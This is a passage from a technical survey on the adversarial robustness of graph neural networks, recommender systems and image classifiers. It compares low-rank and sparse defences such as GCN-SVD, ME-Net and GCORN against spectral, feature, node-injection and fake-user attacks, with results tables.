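| Wisconsin | 40.5 → 36.5 | 45.1 → 42.0 | 47.5 → 41.1 | 61.4 → 57.2 |
| Actor | 26.1 → 25.0 | 27.6 → 25.4 | 28.2 → 26.0 | 33.4 → 28.6 |

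GCN-Jaccard deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, yet it raises clean accuracy on all four heterophilous graphs by 2 to 9 points, the opposite of what the eight-node example would suggest. This is probably because a GCN makes poor use of the edges in these graphs, so it loses little when some are deleted. Whether a defence removes useful signal therefore depends on the GNN as well as the graph. GPRGNN, for example, can adapt to heterophily, and low-rank approximation made it much less accurate on the clean Chameleon graph.

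GJDNet is the most accurate of the four methods throughout, but most of its lead on the heterophilous graphs exists before any attack. GJDNet loses more accuracy under attack than the GCN does on all four of these graphs (8.6 points against 4.1 on Cornell, for example), though the GCN started from a lower accuracy. These results are clearer evidence of better classification on heterophilous graphs than of greater robustness. On Pubmed, two other methods in the study reached 77.1% and 75.2% under the same attack, well above GJDNet's 68.0%. Cui and colleagues did not test an attack designed against GJDNet.

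Under a 5% attack, using a single space instead of three lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 33.8% on Cornell, but only from 85.5% to 83.9% on Cora. Removing the neighbour filter lowered accuracy to 40.8% on Cornell. The filter's effect is hard to explain, because the best settings found for Cornell switch it off for nodes with fewer than six neighbours, and the average node there has about three. A few well-connected nodes may have a large effect on accuracy in such a small graph.

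### Attacks on the graph's spectrum

Edge attacks on an undefended GCN often leave most of their trace in the trailing components, but an attacker can aim at the other components deliberately. Lin, Blaser and Wang (2021), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, introduced SPAC, which looks for the edge changes that maximise

$$\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\lambda_k-\lambda_k'\right)^2},$$

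where $\lambda_k$ and $\lambda_k'$ are the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian before and after the attack, in increasing order. A GCN scales each component of the features by a factor that depends on its eigenvalue, so Lin and colleagues expect large changes in the eigenvalues to disrupt its predictions. SPAC needs no labels and no access to the model.

The search uses projected gradient descent. A faster version considers only the 128 smallest and 64 largest eigenvalues, and recomputes them exactly only once every ten steps. The smallest eigenvalues belong to slowly varying patterns, and a low-rank defence also relies on many of these patterns.

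However, a large change in the eigenvalues does not guarantee much damage. In the homophilous eight-node graph with self-loops, adding the false edge between the groups produces a spectral distance of 0.24, while deleting an edge inside a group produces 0.37. With a budget of one change, SPAC would make the harmless deletion rather than the harmful addition.

Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The table shows the percentage of test nodes that an undefended GCN misclassified after evasion attacks on 5% of the edges. Blogcatalog is a social network of bloggers. PGD is projected gradient descent on the classification error, and the attack in the last row adds the spectral distance to that objective.

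| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Blogcatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 |
| Random changes | 18.9 | 30.1 | 15.3 | 28.0 |
| DICE | 20.5 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 32.9 |
| SPAC | 22.0 | 31.4 | 21.2 | 35.4 |
| PGD | 23.7 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 44.1 |
| PGD with spectral distance | 25.5 | 35.2 | 18.8 | 45.8 |

SPAC beats DICE even though DICE uses the labels, but an attack guided by the model's error does more damage than SPAC on three of the four graphs. Adding the spectral distance to that attack makes it slightly stronger on all four. For poisoning, adding the distance to Metattack raised the error from 42.7% to 48.9% on Cora, changed it by less than a percentage point on Citeseer and Blogcatalog, and slightly lowered it on Polblogs.

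These tests used an undefended GCN, so they don't measure how well SPAC works against a low-rank defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues' successful attacks on GCN-SVD disturbed the leading singular values more than attacks on a GCN did, so it is plausible that SPAC would also work against truncation. But those attacks also used the classification error to choose which disturbances to make.

### Injected nodes that fit in

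An attacker who cannot change existing edges may still be able to add nodes to the graph, for example by creating accounts or publishing papers. Node injection attacks add such nodes, choose their features and connect them to the graph. According to *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026), one of these attacks, HAO, also requires the new nodes to preserve homophily, which makes them harder to notice.

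The homophilous eight-node graph shows why structure alone may not reveal an injected node. Suppose an attacker adds a ninth node with a self-loop and joins it to all four members of the first group. The group now has five members, but the block structure is intact. The rank is still 2, the singular values are 5 and 4, and truncation to rank 2 changes nothing. If the new node has the other group's feature, −1, the blended value of each of the four original members falls from 1 to 0.6.

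A defence that compares features could still catch this node because its features differ from those of its neighbours. The attacker can respond by copying some of the neighbours' features. For example, suppose the earlier paper with the word vector $(1,1,0,1,0,0)$ is linked to an injected paper with the vector $(1,0,1,0,1,1)$. They share one of the six words that occur in either, so their Jaccard score is 0.17. GCN-Jaccard keeps the edge at its threshold of zero, even though three of the injected paper's four words can come from another class. Copying more words makes the node harder to detect but also weakens its effect. A stricter threshold therefore limits the damage per injected node, but it also removes more genuine edges.

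### The strongest feature attack on a linearised GCN

Changing the features of existing nodes leaves $A$ exactly as it was, so its rank and sparsity cannot reveal the attack. Mafi and colleagues worked out the most disruptive change of this kind for a GCN without ReLU. If the attacker adds a matrix $\Delta X$ to the features of a network with $L$ layers, the class scores change by

$$\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W,$$

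where $W$ is the product of the weight matrices. The attacker wants to make the largest singular value of this change as large as possible, subject to $\|\Delta X\|_F^2\le\gamma$. The best choice is

$$\Delta X^*=\sqrt{\gamma}\;v_1w_1^\top.$$

Here $v_1$ is the leading eigenvector of $\hat{A}$ and $w_1$ is the feature direction that $W$ magnifies most, both scaled to length 1.

The proof uses the fact that the largest singular value of a product cannot exceed the product of the largest singular values of its factors. The largest eigenvalue of $\hat{A}$ is always 1, and the Frobenius norm limits the largest singular value of $\Delta X$ to $\sqrt\gamma$. The change in the scores is therefore at most $\sqrt\gamma\,\sigma_1(W)$, where $\sigma_1(W)$ is the largest singular value of $W$, and $\Delta X^*$ reaches that limit.

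The entry of $v_1$ for a node with $d$ neighbours is proportional to $\sqrt{d+1}$, regardless of the number of layers. A node with 20 neighbours therefore receives a change 3.2 times as large as a node with one neighbour does. Edge attacks usually do the opposite and favour nodes with few neighbours. Mafi and colleagues call the result a separation principle, because the graph alone determines how much to change each node and the weights alone determine which features to change.

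A low-rank filter would let the attack through, although this is an inference and not something they tested. A filter that truncates $\hat{A}$ keeps the component with eigenvalue 1, however small $r$ is, so for fixed weights the linearised network would respond to $\Delta X^*$ exactly as it did without the filter. GCN-SVD differs from this case because it truncates $A$ before normalising and trains new weights. Entezari and colleagues' version also replaces the features with a rank-10 approximation, which could remove some of the change. But $\Delta X^*$ has rank 1 and the same sign at every node, so it probably overlaps with the leading component of any non-negative feature matrix, and the overlapping part would survive.

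The smoothness penalty would not help either. The normalised Laplacian with self-loops maps $v_1$ to zero, so adding $\Delta X^*$, the strongest feature attack in this setting, leaves $\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat{L}X)$ unchanged.

### How much damage the attack does

Mafi and colleagues tested the attack, SepAttack, on ordinary two-layer GCNs with ReLU. The table gives accuracy in per cent when $\|\Delta X\|_F=10$. In the two middle columns, a random vector replaces one factor of $\Delta X^*$.

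| Graph | No attack | Random features, correct node sizes | Random nodes, correct features | SepAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 65.4 |
| Citeseer | 74.6 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 62.1 |
| Cora-ML | 85.5 | 85.4 | 74.3 | 28.1 |
| Pubmed | 86.1 | 86.0 | 75.0 | 42.4 |

Both factors matter, but the comparison exaggerates the importance of node degree. A random node vector contains positive and negative entries, which cancel when the GCN blends neighbours. When Mafi and colleagues instead changed every node by the same amount in the direction $w_1$, the attack was only 3 to 10 points weaker than SepAttack. Most of the graph's contribution seems to come from pushing all nodes in the same direction.

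The formula also maximizes only the change in the scores, not the number of wrong predictions. SepAttack lowered accuracy by 57 points on Cora-ML and 44 on Pubmed, while projected gradient descent lowered it by 76 and 64. Pushing every node's scores in one direction does not cause errors on nodes that already belong to the favoured class.

Features in Cora and Citeseer record only whether a word is present, so a real attacker could not make the fractional changes that the attack in the table makes. Mafi and colleagues therefore derived a targeted version that adds or removes whole words. With five changes to the target's own words, it misled the GCN on 23.0% of targets on Cora and 19.5% on Citeseer, compared with 19.5% and 10.5% for Nettack restricted to features. It took 5 to 12 milliseconds per target, while Nettack took 350 to 420. Part of SepAttack's lead may come from ignoring Nettack's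 rule about which words plausibly occur together, since both attacks use the same linearised score.

These success rates are low compared with those of edge attacks. In the 2026 benchmark, changing a single edge misled a GCN on up to 32% of targets on Cora, although the targets differ. Protecting the edges would still stop the more efficient attacks on citation networks.

SepAttack doesn't depend on homophily. On Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, its average error rate was 6.5 to 11.9 points higher than that of the best gradient-based attack tested. Mafi and colleagues suggest that their theory describes these graphs less well because the largest eigenvalue of each graph's normalised adjacency matrix exceeds 2. That cannot be true of the matrix in their proof, whose largest eigenvalue is 1 for every undirected graph.

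They also trained GCNs to give stable outputs when $\Delta X^*$ is added or subtracted. On the standard split with 20 labels per class, this raised accuracy under SepAttack from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. On Pubmed the gain was only 2 points. The evaluation used the same attack as the training, so it doesn't show whether the network resists changes in other directions.

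### Orthonormal weights

Instead of cleaning the graph, a defender can limit how strongly the network magnifies a change in its input. The largest such factor is the network's Lipschitz constant. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, consider the probability that a change to the features of size at most $\epsilon$ moves the output by more than $\sigma$. For a GCN they bound it by

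$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W^{(i)}\|_1\right)\sum_u\hat{w}_u,$$

where $\hat{w}_u$ adds up the normalised weights of all walks of $L-1$ steps from node $u$.

Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude that feature attacks are harder on sparse graphs because a change can spread along fewer walks. The normalisation weakens this argument. If every node has the same number of neighbours, whether 3 or 300, each $\hat{w}_u$ is exactly 1. The sum of the $\hat{w}_u$ becomes smaller when degrees are uneven, which is common in sparse graphs but is a different property from sparsity. A second version of their bound uses the largest $\hat{w}_u$ instead of the sum, and uneven degrees make that version worse. For example, in a two-layer network, a hub with 100 neighbours that have no other edges has $\hat{w}_u=10$.

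The defender can control the weights more easily than the graph. The resulting defence, GCORN, moves each weight matrix towards the nearest matrix with orthonormal columns, whose singular values are all 1. In its simplest form, each iteration replaces a singular value $s$ with $s(3-s^2)/2$, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. GCORN repeats this calculation in every training step. The amount of computation depends on the size of the weight matrices, whereas for a singular value decomposition of the graph it depends on the number of nodes.

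Mafi and colleagues point out that shrinking the weights alone gives no protection because it reduces the attack's effect and the margin between classes in the same proportion. If the columns of both weight matrices are orthonormal, however, all the singular values of their product are 1, so the network doesn't magnify any one feature direction $w_1$ more than the others it uses. This should remove the direction that SepAttack targets, but neither group's experiments test that prediction.

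GCORN raised a GCN's accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks on the features from 54.1% to 71.1% on Cora and from 52.3% to 65.6% on Citeseer, but only from 67.5% to 68.1% on ogbn-arxiv. Parseval regularisation, an older way of encouraging orthonormal weights, reached 68.6% on Cora, so most of the gain there comes from encouraging orthonormal weights, not from GCORN's particular method of doing so. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) also describes RobustCRF, which leaves a trained network unchanged and adjusts its predictions so that similar inputs receive similar outputs.

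GCORN also helps against changes to the edges. Abbahaddou and colleagues prove a separate bound for this case, and it also depends on the weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent after standard attacks changed 10% of the edges.

| Attack and graph | GCN | GCN-SVD | GCN-Jaccard | GNNGuard | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack, Cora | 73.0 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Metattack, Citeseer | 63.2 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 73.7 |
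| Metattack, Pubmed | 60.7 | 82.1 | 62.9 | 84.8 | 71.8 |
| DICE, Cora | 74.9 | 72.2 | 76.9 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| DICE, Cora-ML | 78.3 | 58.7 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 81.1 |

GCORN, which does not change any edges, was more accurate than GCN-SVD in ten of the twelve combinations of attack and graph tested. The two exceptions were Metattack and projected gradient descent on Pubmed, where even a model that uses no edges is accurate.

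## Low-rank and sparse data outside graphs: images and recommender systems

A digital photograph is a matrix of pixel values, and a shop's sales record is a table of customers and products. Both are often described as close to low-rank, so the reasoning behind GCN-SVD might apply to them too. Clean inputs would be close to low-rank, an attack would move them away, and projecting them back would remove the attack. Entezari (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks With Low-Rank Factorization*, argues that this holds for graphs, images and recommender systems because unnoticeable changes appear mainly in the trailing components, the same reason already given for Nettack.

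This reasoning holds only under three conditions. Clean inputs must lie close enough to the low-rank or sparse set for the filter to keep what the model needs. Most of the attack's change to the input must fall outside that set. Finally, an attacker who knows about the filter must have no equally harmful change to make within the set.

The informed attacker is the hardest case, as a short calculation shows. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, and let the filter be a projection $P$ onto $k$ of the input's $d$ directions. A small change of length $\epsilon$ can raise the error by about $\epsilon\|g\|$ without the filter and by about $\epsilon\|Pg\|$ with it. Random noise keeps only about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of its length after filtering, which is 31% if the filter keeps 100 of 1,024 directions, but an attacker can choose a change along $Pg$, which passes through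 at full length. The filter helps against this attacker only if $\|Pg\|$ is much smaller than $\|g\|$, but a model trained on filtered inputs has to rely on the directions that the filter keeps.

### Fake users in recommender systems

A recommender system's data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most entries are empty, and the table works like the adjacency matrix of a graph whose edges join users only to items. An attacker can add rows by opening fake accounts, much as node injection adds nodes to a graph. The aim is usually to raise a target item's hit ratio, which *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) defines as the fraction of genuine users whose top $K$ recommendations would include the item.

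Many recommenders are already low-rank models. *Adversarial Recommendation* (2018), for example, assumes matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from the dot product of the two lists. Low rank alone gives little protection against attacks. In *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023), one attack on a matrix factorisation model raised the target items' hit ratio from 0 to 99.8% on a film-ratings dataset.

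Entezari and Papalexakis (2022), in *Low-rank Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Recommender Systems*, therefore filtered the user-item table before training. Their first test used data from Gowalla, a location-sharing network. The data covered 13,100 users and 14,000 items, and 99.7% of the entries were empty. The attack trained a stand-in recommender and adjusted the profiles of 131 fake users to promote items that were already popular. The defence rebuilt the user-item table from its leading components, either as a whole or in small patches. The next table gives hit ratios for the top 50 recommendations, in per cent. The overall figures measure the recommender's general performance on the attacked data.

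| Filter | Overall, attacked | Target items, clean | Target items, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 10.2 | 14.2 |
| Whole table, rank 5,000 | 75.8 | 10.5 | 12.3 |
| Whole table, rank 3,500 | 70.9 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Patches of size 100, rank 90 | 76.1 | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Patches of size 300, rank 80 | 75.1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| Patches of size 150, rank 20 | 71.7 | 10.9 | 10.0 |

The filter reduces the effect of this attack, but the clean table is not close to low-rank in any strong sense. Rebuilding the whole table without making the recommendations worse takes about 5,000 components, and with 3,500 the overall hit ratio drops by 5 points.

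The best setting with patches is hard to interpret. If the patches are square, an average patch of size 100 has only about 30 filled entries, so its rank is at most about 30 and a rank-90 approximation leaves it unchanged. Only unusually dense patches would change. Popular items may well fall in such patches, which could explain the result, but the filter would then be changing a few dense patches instead of projecting the data onto a low-rank set.

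There is also evidence that the fake users show up in the leading components, not the trailing ones. When Entezari and Papalexakis plotted the users by the first two principal components, the two strongest patterns of variation, the fake users stood apart from the genuine ones. A classifier that used the first 20 principal components found about 85% of the fake users. Removing the users it flagged lowered the targets' hit ratio to 11.0%, about the same as with the filter. However, a defender needs examples of an attack's fake users to train such a classifier.

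Fake users can easily produce a leading component if they resemble one another. Suppose all 131 choose the same 42 items, the average number for a genuine user. Their block of the table then has a singular value of $\sqrt{131\times 42}\approx 74$. The squares of all the table's singular values add up to about 556,000, so the 5,001st largest cannot exceed 10.6. Truncation to rank 5,000 therefore keeps at least 85% of the strength of the false pattern, although other methods would easily spot identical profiles.

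The second test used 943 users' ratings of 1,682 films. Entezari and Papalexakis added 250 fake users, half from the first attack and half from one that uses a generative network to imitate real users' ratings. In the study's headline result, the filter lowered the target films' hit ratio in the top 10 from 23.5% to 15.7%. Without any attack, the same filter raised that ratio from 14.3% to 17.0%. The filtered system therefore recommended the target films more often without the attack than with it, so removing the attack cannot explain the whole change.

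One such effect is that the filter fills in empty entries with estimated ratings. In a related experiment, low-rank reconstruction improved recommendations for both clean and attacked tables up to a rank of 120, as ordinary smoothing would. Entezari and Papalexakis tried to separate the two effects by projecting the model's vectors onto the leading components without adding ratings. This helped a little, but the large gains came only when they also added ratings. Neither attack accounted for the filter, so the experiments didn't test it against an attacker who knows about it.

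### Matrix completion and sparse filters for images

The evidence that clean data are close to low-rank is better for images. In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) counted how many singular values it takes to capture 90% of an image's energy (the sum of its squared pixel values). The count was below five for the vast majority of images in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and SVHN (house numbers). It was about 10 out of 64 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs.

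But an approximation that keeps 90% of an image's energy can still lose much of what matters. If the pixels average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25, a uniform grey image, which has rank 1, holds 80% of the energy and shows none of the picture's content. The 10% left out also has about 30 times the energy of an attack that changes every pixel by 8/255, a common limit in experiments. A filter strict enough to remove such an attack may remove far more of the image than of the attack.

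ME-Net, the defence that Yang and colleagues built on this structure, first sets randomly chosen pixels to zero. It then treats these pixels as missing entries in a matrix and estimates them, for example by minimising the nuclear norm. The random deletions should break up the attacker's carefully arranged pattern, while the estimation restores the image's overall structure. The network trains on ten reconstructions of each image and classifies a new image from one.

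In the first tests, ME-Net correctly classified 91.8% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 7.6% for the undefended network. The attacker changed each pixel by up to 8/255, computing the changes on a separately trained copy of the undefended network. ME-Net also kept 93.0% accuracy against an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then tested ME-Net with an attack designed for it. They used a version that estimates the missing pixels by discarding small singular values. The original study's attack, which ignores the filter when computing gradients, left this version with 35% accuracy, or 50% if the network had also trained on attacked images (adversarial training). Tramèr and colleagues' main change was to average the gradient over 40 random selections of pixels at every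 step, which reduced accuracy to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training without ME-Net gives more than 40%, so adding the filter made the network less robust, probably because the attack used during training was too weak.

Tramèr and colleagues also compared the filter's output with its input and found that the estimation step barely changed the image, so the output was roughly the original with pixels missing. Much of this version's apparent strength must therefore have come from the random deletions, which disrupted the earlier attacks, and not from low rank. Yang and colleagues had found that an attack confined to a low-rank subspace was weaker than the ordinary one, but their tests did not adequately account for the randomness, so that comparison is also weak evidence.

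A defence based on sparsity did no better in the same study. It represents an image as a sum of cosine waves and keeps only the few largest. Its designers meant it for attacks that change a small number of pixels by any amount, and claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels. That claim was implausible, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the filter and fooled the network by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 reported for an undefended network.

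A change to a single pixel spreads its energy over all the waves. A filter that kept 40 of the 784 waves in a digit would on average let through only 5% of that energy, which is why attacks that ignore the filter fail. But an attacker who can differentiate through the filter can choose pixels whose changes reinforce one another after filtering.

### Noise inside and outside an image's own patterns

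A more recent result gives a reason to expect that changes outside the low-rank structure do the most harm. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove that the Lipschitz constant of a network with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each feature across a batch of inputs, can grow exponentially with the number of layers. This can happen even if every weight matrix is orthogonal and so magnifies nothing.

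A batch of two inputs with two features shows the mechanism. Let

$$Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.01&-0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

$Y$ has rank 1 and $X$ has rank 2, but they differ by only 0.014. Rotating the features by 39.3° and rescaling each column to length 1, the normalisation used in the proof, leaves $Y$ unchanged. In $X$, the large entries nearly cancel in the second column, so rescaling magnifies the small ones, and the column becomes about $(0.995,-0.100)$. After this one layer, the two matrices differ by 0.10, about seven times as much as before. With suitable weights in every layer, this growth compounds. Such a network can never increase the rank of a matrix without full rank, so the outputs end up a fixed distance apart however close the inputs were.

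Soleymani and colleagues tested the idea on images by adding four kinds of random noise with equal energy. The first changed every pixel independently. The second changed only the image's singular values, so it stayed within the patterns already present. The third added one random vector to every row, and the fourth added one to every column. They used small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a 56-layer network for CIFAR-10, all with batch normalisation. Changing only the singular values did the least damage. With the other kinds of noise, accuracy and confidence generally dropped at lower noise levels.

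This supports part of the argument for filtering, but it also shows that rank is the wrong thing to measure. Adding one vector to every row is a rank-one change that often left the image's effective rank the same or lower, yet it did more harm than noise within the image's patterns. Truncation would also tend to keep this change while removing independent pixel noise. In a 28 by 28 image with a noise level of 0.1 per pixel, the change has a single singular value of 2.8, while the largest singular value of independent pixel noise is only about 1.1. To remove both, a defender would have to know the clean image's patterns, which can only be approximated from the attacked image.

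The theorem is also only loosely related to the experiments. In the proof, the matrix holds a batch of inputs, one per row, whereas the experiments concern the rank of a single picture. A trained network also normally applies stored averages when it classifies new images, which makes batch normalisation a fixed rescaling, so the mechanism in the proof would no longer operate. The growth isn't typical either. When Soleymani and colleagues compared generic pairs of nearby inputs, the differences hardly grew with depth. Networks without batch normalisation lost accuracy more gradually in their tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so normalisation may still matter, perhaps for another reason.

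### Attacks that are themselves low-rank

All four kinds of noise were random, whereas an attacker would choose the change deliberately. Entezari's thesis covers deliberate attacks on images protected by TensorShield, a filter that rebuilds images from a low-rank decomposition of several pictures at once. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, TensorShield raised a network's accuracy under the projected gradient descent attack from 11.1% to 51.5%, compared with 44.6% for a defence based on image compression. Entezari then built a low-rank attack, which made the pictures visibly noisy and pixelated, and concluded that an attacker could not use it unnoticed.

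Her attack followed LowBlow's method, which puts components of the clean input into the attacker's change. An image's components are usually much larger than those of a barely visible change, so the result was predictably easy to see. The experiment rules out that method, but a search for small low-rank changes could still succeed.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, present evidence that effective changes to images are low-rank to begin with. Their theoretical argument treats the network as linear near the image. If $m$ is the lead of the correct class over the runner-up and $w$ is the gradient of the runner-up's score minus that of the correct class, the smallest change that closes the gap is

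$$\delta^*=\frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

This change lies in the space spanned by the gradients of the class scores, which has at most one dimension per class, far fewer than the number of pixels. The set of useful directions is low-dimensional, but the change itself can still have high rank as a matrix of pixels. For example, a change that brightens only the diagonal of a square image is a single direction but has full rank. We therefore can't infer from this argument what a filter based on singular values would do.

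Liu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that about 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero, so the attacks mainly affected a minority of the singular values. They also rebuilt each perturbation from only the top 20% of its singular values. The median size of these truncated perturbations was 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the originals. Truncation can only make a perturbation smaller, so the larger figure is presumably the size at which the truncated version still fools the network. If so, an attacker who drops four fifths of the components needs only 7% more distortion.

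This weakens a rank filter because the filter works best on changes spread thinly over many components. In a single-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of size 2.4 spread evenly over all the components has singular values of 0.16, weaker than much of the detail in a photograph. Concentrated in ten components, the same change has singular values of 0.76, and a filter that removes everything up to that strength also removes more of the photograph. As with false edges, the filter can still remove a low-rank change that is weak and lies outside the image's leading components on both sides. The figures here come from networks without a filter, so they don't show how often an attack aimed at the filter could avoid removal.

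A restricted search also helps attackers who can see only a network's predicted labels. These attackers try many random changes to an image and learn from the resulting labels. Liu and colleagues trained a second network on gradients from a different model and different pictures, then used it to limit the random changes to a small set of promising directions. For one such attack on ImageNet, the median change needed fell from 1.63 to 1.07 against a vision transformer and from 2.05 to 1.40 against EfficientNet, another image classifier. An older attack assumes that photographs consist of a low-rank background and a sparse foreground, and alters only the foreground. It needed a change of 16.33 against EfficientNet, so knowing the structure of the clean image helped the attacker much less than knowing the structure of the gradients.

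### Low rank in certificates

Low-rank structure can support a guarantee against all attacks up to a certain size, whereas a filter may fail against a new attack. Liu and colleagues note that Awasthi and colleagues used low-rank representations in 2020 to strengthen certified robustness. Randomised smoothing shows how such a gain is possible. For images, it classifies copies with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel, then chooses the class with the most votes. If that class gets a share $p$ of the votes, no change to the image shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can overturn the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $p=0.9$, the guaranteed distance is $1.28\sigma$.

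More noise would extend the guarantee but make the copies harder to classify. If the network first projects each copy onto 200 of a colour image's 3,072 directions, only about a quarter of the noise's length remains. The network can then tolerate a larger $\sigma$ at the same $p$, provided that the clean image loses little in the projection. The guarantee covers every change within the stated distance, including changes entirely inside the low-rank set. It therefore depends on clean images being close to low-rank, but not on where the attacker's changes lie.

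## Low-rank and sparse weights in other neural networks

A GCN layer computes $\hat{A}XW$, and either $\hat{A}$ or $W$ can be made low-rank and sparse. Graph defences do this to $\hat{A}$, which controls how information flows between nodes. The filters for images and recommender data also act on the model's input. Compression instead changes the learned weights $W$, usually to save memory and computation, and it works on any neural network.

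Low rank and sparsity can have opposite effects on robustness in the graph and in the weights. Normalisation keeps the largest eigenvalue of $\hat{A}$ at 1, so deleting edges cannot make the blending step magnify a change in the features. The weights have no such fixed scale. If training confines them to a few patterns, those patterns may have to become stronger to keep the classes apart, and an attacker can then use them to magnify a small change in the input.

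### Fewer singular values, but larger ones

The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ measures the total size of the weights. Its square is the sum of the squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. The largest singular value, $\|W\|_2$, is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a change in its input.

If a 100 by 100 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10 and all 100 singular values are equal, each is 1. If only four are non-zero and those four are equal, each is 5. The low-rank layer can therefore magnify a change in its input five times as much, even though both matrices have the same Frobenius norm. Three such layers in a row could magnify the change 125 times if the output of each falls in the directions to which the next is most sensitive.

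Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, extend this reasoning to matrices that are only approximately low-rank. Suppose that the $k$ leading singular values of an $h\times h$ matrix make up all but a share $\epsilon$ of their sum, and that the $k$-th is $1-\beta$ times the first. Then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-h\epsilon^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F\;\le\;\|W\|_2\;\le\;\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\;\|W\|_F.$$

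For the matrix with four singular values, the lower bound is exactly 5. The upper bound is 25, although the largest singular value cannot exceed the Frobenius norm of 10. The main theorem gives only the upper bound. This bound limits how sensitive a layer could be, so it cannot show that compression makes the layer more sensitive. The lower bound can show this, but for $h=100$ it applies only if the trailing singular values make up less than a tenth of the sum.

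A second bound covers neuron sparsity, in which a few rows of $W$ dominate. Each row holds the weights leading into one neuron. If the attacker may change every input value by up to a fixed amount, the most that the layer can magnify this is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, $\|W\|_\infty$. With $k$, $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ now describing these row sums,

$$\|W\|_\infty\le\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{hk_r}+h\epsilon_r}{k}\;\|W\|_F,$$

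where $k_r$ is the number of weights that dominate each row and $\epsilon_r$ is the share of the row's length that they leave out.

The positions of the remaining weights therefore matter as much as their number. If all 10,000 weights of a 100 by 100 matrix are 0.1, its Frobenius norm is 10 and every row sum is 10. Keeping only 400 weights and raising them to 0.5 leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged, but the largest row sum becomes 50 if those weights fill four rows and 2 if each row keeps four of them. Removing 96% of the weights can thus make the layer five times as sensitive to this kind of attack or only a fifth as sensitive.

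All these comparisons keep the total size of the weights fixed, but compressing a trained matrix reduces it. If a defender truncates the matrix with 100 singular values of 1 to rank 4, its largest singular value stays at 1 and its Frobenius norm falls from 10 to 2. Sensitivity rises only if later training increases the remaining singular values.

Barsbey and colleagues bound a whole network by multiplying the bounds for its layers and correcting for how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up. In a test on handwritten digits, using networks with two hidden layers of varying rank, this bound correlated at 0.947 with the measured increase in error under attack but was about ten times too large. The high correlation is modest evidence for the formula, because only the rank varied and any quantity that changes steadily with rank would also correlate well.

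### Attacks on compressible networks

In their first experiment, Barsbey and colleagues tested the mechanism directly by training a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. They added a nuclear-norm penalty and rescaled the weights at every step to keep the Frobenius norm constant. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell sharply and the attacks aligned more closely with the leading singular directions. The attacks also caused larger changes in the hidden layer relative to the size of its values. This relative increase matters because a layer that magnified the image and the attack equally would give the attacker no advantage.

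In a similar network for CIFAR-10, attacks on the ordinary version used all 20 of the leading directions examined, while attacks on the compressible version concentrated on a few. A gradient-based attack on one image settled on one of these few directions within six steps. An attack with access only to the network's output scores took about 200 steps to find one.

The pattern held for larger image classifiers. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained transformers, ViT to classify CIFAR-10 and Swin to classify SVHN, with a penalty that favours neuron sparsity. The table gives the accuracy of each in per cent.

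| Penalty strength | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, no attack | 92.0 | 92.6 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 82.9 |
| ViT, attacked | 38.3 | 36.2 | 36.9 | 21.9 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| Swin, no attack | 88.9 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.5 |
| Swin, attacked | 38.4 | 36.0 | 35.7 | 32.6 | 15.5 | 8.3 |

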